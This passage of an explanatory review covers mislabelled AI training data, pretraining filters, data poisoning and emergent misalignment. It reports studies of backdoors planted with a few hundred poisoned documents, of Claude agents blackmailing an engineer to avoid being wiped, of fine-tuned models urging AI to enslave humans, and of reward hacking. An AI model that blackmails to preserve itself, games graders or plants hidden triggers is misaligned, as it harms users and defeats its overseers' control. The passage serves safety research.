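On a hard question with a correct label, weak models mostly fail and strong ones succeed, so d is close to 1. If the label is wrong, better models match it less often. The detector fits the answers to each question twice, with d fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and ranks questions by how much better the fit with d at 0 explains the answers.

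Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and about 20,000 questions from seven tests. A language model that combined the outputs of several strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. If strong models make the same mistake, their answers will conflict with a correct label, and both the detector and the judge will mistakenly flag that label as wrong.

Many of the errors came from assigning labels by a mechanical rule. One test pairs a short, correct answer with a detailed one into which its developers had inserted a mistake, and labels the short one as better, but some of the detailed answers were still better. In other cases, a new test had copied an old one's errors, or no single answer was best. Land and Bikel also noticed that one highly ranked reward model, which scores other models' answers, matched the suspected errors 78% of the time, compared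 with 38% for similar models. That model may have been trained on the test questions or tuned too closely to them.

### Errors that come from the instructions

Labellers can follow their instructions perfectly and still produce labels that are wrong for the purpose. Developers often use pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, to teach chatbots to be safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined two widely used collections of such pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is the safer one, but it may still be unsafe. In the part of HH-RLHF that the paper used, the rejected answer is the less helpful one. For example, when a user asked for a senator's home address, the preferred answer began "Sure" and the rejected one was a polite refusal.

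GPT-4o-mini, a language model, classified each answer separately. It labelled 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16% | 8% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 82% | 5% |
| Safe | Safe | 2% | 85% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 2% |

Kumar and colleagues' description of the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted" fits only the pairs in the last row of the table. In most of the other pairs, both answers are safe or both are unsafe by the judge's yes-or-no standard. A pair of unsafe answers can still teach a model that one is worse, as the labellers intended. But a developer who treats the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as examples of good behaviour will mostly be showing the model harmful answers.

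The judge's errors probably don't weaken this finding. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of 200 answers from other tests, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed a harm. If it erred in the same way here, the true share of unsafe preferred answers is higher than 82%.

Written instructions can also leave out what the original labellers knew. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a set of rules for deciding whether politicians' statements about European summits claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. Labellers who had trained together reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labellers who had only the written rules reached about 0.43. The trained group had apparently settled many borderline cases in discussion without writing the answers down.

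Tai and Li propose a procedure for finding such gaps. A language model applies the written rules to documents that already have labels, and a researcher reads five to ten cases from each group of frequent disagreements between the model's labels and the existing ones. If the rules clearly support one of the two labels, the other is a mistake. If the rules are vague or contradict each other, someone should rewrite them and test the new version on documents that weren't used in the diagnosis. Tai and Li separate out cases that need a new decision about what the category means, because better wording will not resolve them. Rewriting reduced the targeted errors in both sets of rules they tried.

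Few teams can foresee all the labelling rules they will need. Volkov and colleagues repeatedly revised their guidelines as labellers asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They had expected earlier research on ImageNet's faults to let them write reliable guidelines in advance.

Finer categories leave more room for doubt about labels. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, about half of them with unsafe behaviour. Five reviewers checked every label. They changed only 5 of the safe or unsafe verdicts, but made 165 changes to the labels that describe where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Scores on this test are therefore more reliable for spotting unsafe behaviour than for explaining it.

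### When disagreement is not error

Even careful labellers disagree. According to Guo, two separate relabellings of ImageNet agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. The usual remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote, which works very well against independent mistakes. In the example of the 10,000 messages, if three people labelled each message instead of one and their mistakes were independent, the majority would catch 97 of the 100 dangerous messages and wrongly flag only 12 safe ones. The share of false alarms among flagged messages would fall from 69% to 11%.

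Majority voting does not correct mistakes that all the labellers share, such as those caused by their instructions. It also discards minority views, even when the minority is right or the question has no single right answer, which matters most for judgements of harm.

Imagine that 100 people, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, judge two messages. The first contains a phrase that people in group B know as a threat against them, and 8 people from A and 18 from B call the message harmful. The second is a crude joke, which 21 from A and 5 from B call harmful.

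| What the developer keeps | Message with the threat | Crude joke |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless |
| Share of all labellers who see harm | 26% | 26% |
| Share in each group | A: 10%, B: 90% | A: 26%, B: 25% |

Only the last row distinguishes the two messages. Even this difference would not be visible with the small number of labellers normally used. If five people drawn from this pool judge each message, about a third of messages will have no labeller from group B.

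A disagreement between groups of labellers can still be a kind of error. For example, the group in the majority may not have known what a phrase meant. The developer can explain the phrase and ask them again. If most of them change their minds, they lacked information and the majority label was wrong. If they understand the phrase and still think it harmless, the groups have different standards, and collecting more labels will only measure the difference more precisely. The developer can also check reliability by showing people the same message twice, some weeks apart, because guesses are more likely to change than settled views.

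The simplest way to keep the spread of views is to train the model on the share of labellers who chose each answer, often called a soft label. With the loss function normally used for this, the best prediction for both messages above is 26%, and the developer can then decide whether 26% is enough for a warning. A more informative approach is to predict each group's answer separately and combine the predictions by an explicit rule. Both approaches need many labels per example. CIFAR-10 has a version with about 50 human votes per image, but most datasets have nothing similar. Recording labellers' groups also means collecting personal information about them.

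Some rules that sound protective work badly with few labellers. Suppose a developer has ten groups of five labellers and blocks any message that a majority in at least one group finds harmful. If a quarter of the population each group is drawn from objects to the crude joke, at least one group will have a majority against it about 70% of the time by chance.

Some opinions also deserve more weight than others. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that for closely related categories, such as similar species, one expert's label is better than the average of ten from online workers. A chemist's answer on whether a recipe would produce a poisonous gas should likewise outweigh any vote, because that is a question of fact. There is no comparable expert on how much a joke should be allowed to hurt. The developer still has to allow or block the joke, and a record of who objected at least shows whose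 view that decision overrides.

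## Selecting the text and images a generative model is trained on

A pretraining collection can hold billions of web pages, too many for anyone to read, so developers mostly use automatic filters to choose what to keep. They remove pornography and personal data, and some also remove text that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can also add material, such as stories in which an AI behaves well.

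Developers publish little about how they select training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, mentions filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Several leading companies say they filter out harmful content, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

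### How a filter works

The simplest filter deletes every document that contains a term on a word list, or more than a set number of those terms. This is fast, but it ignores context, so a list that includes "pathogen" may delete a hospital's advice on washing hands. Developers can instead use a classifier, a model that estimates from a document's text the probability that it is hazardous, and delete every document that scores above a threshold they set.

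Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 0.1%, or one million, are hazardous. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier might perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | Share of safe documents flagged | Hazardous documents left | Safe documents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 million |

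At the lowest threshold, the filter deletes about 50 safe documents for every hazardous one and still leaves 10,000 hazardous documents. That may be too few to teach a model a whole science, but an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a hidden behaviour. The 50 million safe documents the filter deletes are the ones that most resemble hazardous text, such as virology lectures and laboratory safety manuals, so the model loses the most knowledge in the subjects closest to the one the developer wants to remove.

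Running a classifier on a billion documents takes a lot of compute, so developers often filter with a word list first and run the classifier only on the documents the list flags. This lowers recall somewhat, because hazardous documents that the list misses never reach the classifier. If the list catches 99.5% of a million hazardous documents and the classifier catches 99% of those, about 15,000 remain, compared with 10,000 if the classifier had run on every document.

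### Keeping a model ignorant of a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could stop a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. Such filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its own chatbot can block dangerous questions, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove the blocks and fine-tune it on any data.

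The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A classifier then checked every training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 91% of documents contained fewer than two, so running the classifier took only about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. A stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

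The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge.

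The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the removed subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, generally fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

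O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text. The dataset they used for the attack covers fairly harmless material and is part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. A well-funded group could presumably pay that much, so the filter protects better against amateurs than against such groups.

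Filtering fails when the prompt contains the information that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could find such text. The researchers argue in reply that a person could do the same search without the model, though a novice might still need help to understand the results. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resist these questions too, but no defence withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

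They also added invented documents with false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to confuse the models further, but this often increased the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that these documents taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess well on the test.

These results may not hold for every model or subject. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suggest that filtering works for entire scientific fields but not for niche topics, and they do not know whether it can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

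### Filtering single tokens

A 1,000-token document might contain one hazardous 20-token passage. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either keep that passage or delete 980 harmless tokens with it. Short passages can teach a model a good deal. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built a filter that works on single tokens. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces each unwanted token, so the model never sees it. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

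They expressed the effect as wasted computation. After training with placeholders, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent reduction in computation was only about 30-fold. Both reductions were greater for larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored close to chance, and one generated text describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

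The 7,000-fold figure measures how well a model predicts medical text, not how much computation an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested restoration separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model with placeholders needed about 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining.

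The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers randomly flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold helped make up for a poor classifier but removed more useful text.

Both problems could be worse for the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

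### Unsafe images from safe training data

Web collections also contain material that is illegal to possess, above all images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. Developers can detect images that child-protection organisations have already identified by comparing digital fingerprints of their files with the organisations' lists. Detecting images not on these lists requires a classifier or a human reviewer. Researchers cannot lawfully train a model on child sexual abuse images to measure how much a filter helps, so they experiment with legal material that a company might still want to exclude.

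Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained separate versions of the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. A classifier had flagged 1.2% of their original 7.9 million images for content such as nudity, violence, weapons or self-harm. They varied the share by removing the flagged images or adding copies of them, then tested each version on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe images.

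| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged | 26.4% |
| 5% flagged | 25.5% |
| 1.2% flagged (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by the main classifier | 23.1% |

Removing the flagged images made the model safer without reducing image quality, but most of the unsafe outputs remained. Unsafe images that the filter missed can explain only a little of this, since the rate of unsafe outputs was still 13.6% after the researchers removed every image flagged by any of four classifiers. The researchers suspect that the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that has learned to draw a knife and a frightened face from separate, harmless images may be able to draw a stabbing.

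The share of the cleanest full-size model's outputs rated unsafe ranged from 9% to 19% across the four classifiers, but with all four, more flagged training images led to more unsafe outputs. With ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so a company that tested only with such prompts would see no benefit from filtering.

The share of unsafe images in the training data affected the outputs more than their number did. With the same 96,000 flagged images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe after training on the full collection and 26.2% after training on a collection of one million. Sexual content and nudity in the outputs rose and fell with the flagged share, but hate and self-harm barely changed, perhaps because they depend more on a scene's meaning than on its visible content. A filter is therefore likely to be most useful against sexual images.

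The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe, which undid much of the gain. Unsafe outputs from the model trained on no flagged images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The models trained on more unsafe images also got worse and remained less safe than this one. Friedrich and colleagues think the fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones. A developer who filters the pretraining data should therefore repeat the safety tests after each later stage of training. Replacing the part of the model that interprets the prompt with a version designed for safety also reduced unsafe outputs, to 9.6% before fine-tuning.

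### The dispute over toxic text

Some researchers object that a model needs to see harmful material to learn to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), language models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic text. But a model trained on 10% toxic data responded better to mild steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, and ended up less toxic than models trained on clean data. One explanation is that a model has to represent toxicity clearly before steering can reduce it.

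O'Brien and colleagues also cite two groups who filtered out toxic and other harmful text and then gave their models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models themselves and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues speculatively reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing tendencies from knowledge. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no special information, so a model can learn the tendency from almost any text. The steps for modifying a virus are precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents is unlikely to derive them. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction, but the two papers share several researchers and much of their evidence.

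Rathi and Radford tested the objection for knowledge by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer other ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows, but how well it learns this depends heavily on how the developer removed the subject from the training data.

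Their explanation is that a filtered model only has to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is an insult or a joke. However, the filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they would be a poor basis for a system that must refuse questions about one and answer those about the other.

The case for keeping toxic text also depends on someone correcting the model later and on the correction lasting. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot on a company's own servers but a riskier one for an open-weight model, because a user who removes the correction may be left with a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

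Quality filters remove text that is badly written or uninformative. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models given enough training are not harmed by such text and even benefit from it. This weakens the case for strict quality filters but does not apply directly to hazardous text, which developers remove because a model could learn from it. If large models learn well from poor data, they may also learn well from the hazardous documents that a filter misses.

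### Whose words a filter removes

Filters for toxic or sexual text often react to words that people also use to describe themselves. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters, two word lists and two classifiers, on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

The clearest differences between groups came from a list of sexual words used to build C4, a training dataset. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs had a small difference in the other direction, flagging 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones.

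All these percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. They show that the sexual word list accounts for more of the flags on sentences about women and transgender people, but not how likely a filter is to delete a typical sentence about either group.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. One classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart, which a student wanted to keep as health information. The true rate of needless deletions is probably lower than 88.5%, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students sometimes disagreed with each other, including about sex work. They thought some advertisements degraded the people described, but that removing others would erase the people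 in them from the record.

The audit counted sentences that mention a group, regardless of who wrote them. Word lists of this kind can also remove what the groups themselves write. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that they suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers. A model trained on the remaining text may have less information about these people's lives and serve them less well. The filters also missed much of the harmful text they were meant to remove. A separate safety model classed 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group.

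A classifier that reads the whole sentence should avoid some of these mistakes, but the people who labelled its training data may have shared the same associations. Developers could at least publish how often their filters flag text about different groups, as Stranisci and colleagues recommend. Deleting 50 harmless documents to catch one dangerous one may be justified for hazardous biology. The same ratio is much harder to justify for swearing, especially if the deleted documents come mostly from a few groups of people.

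### Adding examples of good conduct

Web text contains many stories about machines that deceive or attack people. A language model told that it is an AI assistant may behave like the AIs in those stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web data and another on web data with most discussion of AI removed. To the data for the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

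They tested the models on 4,174 questions that offered one good and one bad action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals instead of the developers'. The invented documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
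|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it required no filter. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful option and explains why it rejects that option. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AIs in such situations, so the model had little to guide its answers. The good examples also helped on questions they did not cover, although the same language model had written all the questions in the same two-choice format.

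The benefit persisted after later training. After all four models had received the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model trained with good examples scored an average of 4 percentage points lower on general ability tests. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary model after fine-tuning, which fits the argument that some bad examples make a model easier to correct.

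Developers may not need to restart pretraining to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the fine-tuned model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they included the examples throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead reports benefits from starting early, either at the beginning or a fifth of the way through. Its tests included attacks on the finished models, so the best timing may depend on the kind of failure a developer wants to prevent.

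Tice and colleagues' models were too small to act as agents, and choosing an answer is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, a large part of how current chatbots are trained. Anthropic has tested similar methods on larger models that were trained with reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can do something unethical to reach its goal or save itself. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads company emails, learns that an engineer who plans to wipe it is having an affair, and could blackmail him.

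Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in scenarios where they acted as agents. Kutasov and colleagues think this was largely because the models' safety training consisted mostly of conversations. The models learned little from it about how to behave as agents, so they relied on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

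The researchers generated documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. They also generated stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers further trained existing models, whereas Tice and colleagues pretrained new ones.

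They also compared ways of writing the examples. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptation, in scenarios much like the tests, reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives a careful answer. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests.

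The advice dataset also makes the test results more trustworthy. A developer who trains a model on near-copies of a test cannot use that test to tell whether the model has improved in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

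Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do, or which features of the stories matter. They tested a limited set of situations, and they do not expect good examples to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. Tice and colleagues found that their added documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

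## How small amounts of bad data change a model

A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents in a large collection can still leave thousands behind. The harm they do depends partly on whether a model responds to the share of bad examples in its training data or to their number. A larger collection dilutes whatever the filter missed, but this gives protection only if the share matters.

### Number or share

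Small amounts of bad data are most concerning in data poisoning, in which someone deliberately places examples in training data to change what a model does. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

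Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, as is usual, but used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every size. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a test of harmful requests would have required fine-tuning first.

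The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the share of poisoned text in the largest model's data was about a twentieth of that in the smallest model's. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same average length an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of each model's data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
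|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the backdoor worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

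A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. A model can learn what follows an unusual phrase only from documents containing that phrase, and those are the same 250 whether the collection holds a million documents or a billion. Spoiling a model's answers in general is harder, because clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. The theorem by Kearns and Li, in which the adversary needs about 9% of the examples, covers that case.

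These experiments are far from demonstrating a working attack on a commercial chatbot. The largest model was small by current standards. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training, and earlier findings on that question conflict. They did find in one experiment that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

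### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes makes its effect worse. Poisoned examples that had little effect alone created a backdoor once the researchers mixed them with clean examples of the same kind.

In one experiment, each poisoned example shows a user called Michael asking for the name of a bird and receiving an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier work had shown that training on such names can make a model answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. In the clean examples, users with other names make the same request and receive names from the book that are still in use. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, adopted the nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael.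 Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while answers to other users mostly stayed modern. The model that judged the answers was lenient, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The network then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%. When the researchers instead added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the other digits, the rate fell to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from having more data alone.

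The proposed explanation resembles a problem in medicine. If every patient who takes drugs A and B together gets a rash, their doctor cannot tell which drug causes it. If other patients take only A and get no rash, B is the more likely cause. In the bird experiment, drug A corresponds to the task of naming birds and drug B to the name Michael.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The task takes up much more of each example than a single name does, so linking the persona to the task requires a smaller change. A model trained only on poisoned examples therefore makes that link, and the persona does not appear in conversations about anything else. Clean examples show the task without the persona, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor in an ordinary conversation, from 0 to 1, is

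1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)],

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants c and a describe how strongly the penalty holds back a link to the trigger and to the task. The table uses the values the researchers chose for illustration, c = 1,500 and a = 50.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Predicted strength |
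|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 of the same kind | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 of the same kind | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 of the same kind | 6% |

When matching clean data is plentiful, the last term of the formula nearly vanishes and the strength depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues observed this in models that always trained on plenty of ordinary text. The two results may therefore describe different parts of one curve, though Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and it cannot explain, for example, why a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

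Clean data can weaken the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. But a developer who knows only the share of bad examples in a dataset cannot tell whether the clean data will weaken their effect.

### Emergent misalignment

The bird names changed how a model talked about unrelated subjects, and more harmful examples can do the same. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. They asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.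 Another model rated 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some answers the fine-tuned model recommended that AI enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

The same insecure code did not produce broad misconduct when the user in each training example asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Training on secure code did not produce broad misconduct either. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so they could pass a test made up of such requests.

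The 20% rate comes from questions that Betley and colleagues selected, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. They acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. The rate rose when a question asked for the answer in the form of code, a format closer to the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that reported rates depend on the dataset, model and training set-up, and that a single rate does not show which kinds of misconduct it includes.

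Many groups have reproduced the basic effect. Betley and colleagues list studies that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, with misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found it after reinforcement learning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). However, most of the training data came from language models. When researchers used incorrect answers written by people, the models gave misaligned answers but were also often incoherent, so it is less clear how much damage ordinary human mistakes would do.

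Bad examples also differ greatly in their influence, so two datasets with the same number and share of them can have very different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% gave 20%.

Researchers have offered several explanations:

- **Intent.** Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the answers. Secretly giving a user flawed code implies a malicious assistant, while supplying it on request does not.
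- **Persona.** Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that the fine-tuning strengthens. One of them corresponds to a "toxic persona", and it also becomes active on questions that have nothing to do with code. Changing the strength of such patterns changes how misaligned the model is, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.
- **Ease of learning.** Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, show that a model can learn to give bad advice in one subject only, but that this takes an extra penalty in training. Being bad in general fits the training data with a lower loss and is more stable when the parameters change slightly.

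These accounts are mostly compatible. The second describes what changes inside the model, and the third explains why training produces that change first. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work that traces the persona patterns back to pretraining documents, which fits the evidence that stories about badly behaved AIs can shape a model. Betley and colleagues found the problem in a model that had received only pretraining, so it is now hard to defend the rival account that the safety training of commercial chatbots creates it, as some people had suspected.

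Several defences reduce the effect. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, a model became misaligned only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, and a little further training on good examples notably reduced the misaligned behaviour. But Clarke and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with such defences behaved well on ordinary questions and badly on questions that resembled the original training data. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

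Inoculation prompting is another defence. Developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave that way only when asked. Anthropic reports that a model trained this way on examples of cheating on software tests did not learn to cheat. Clarke and colleagues found a weakness when they trained a model on similar examples, in which an assistant exploits the way a task is graded. After training on the bad examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, slightly more than the untrained model's 4.3%. After training on a mixture of one fifth bad examples and four fifths clean ones, the figure rose to 15.7%. It stayed at about 4% under a normal instruction, as intended, so the protective instruction had become a trigger for misaligned answers.

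### Subliminal learning

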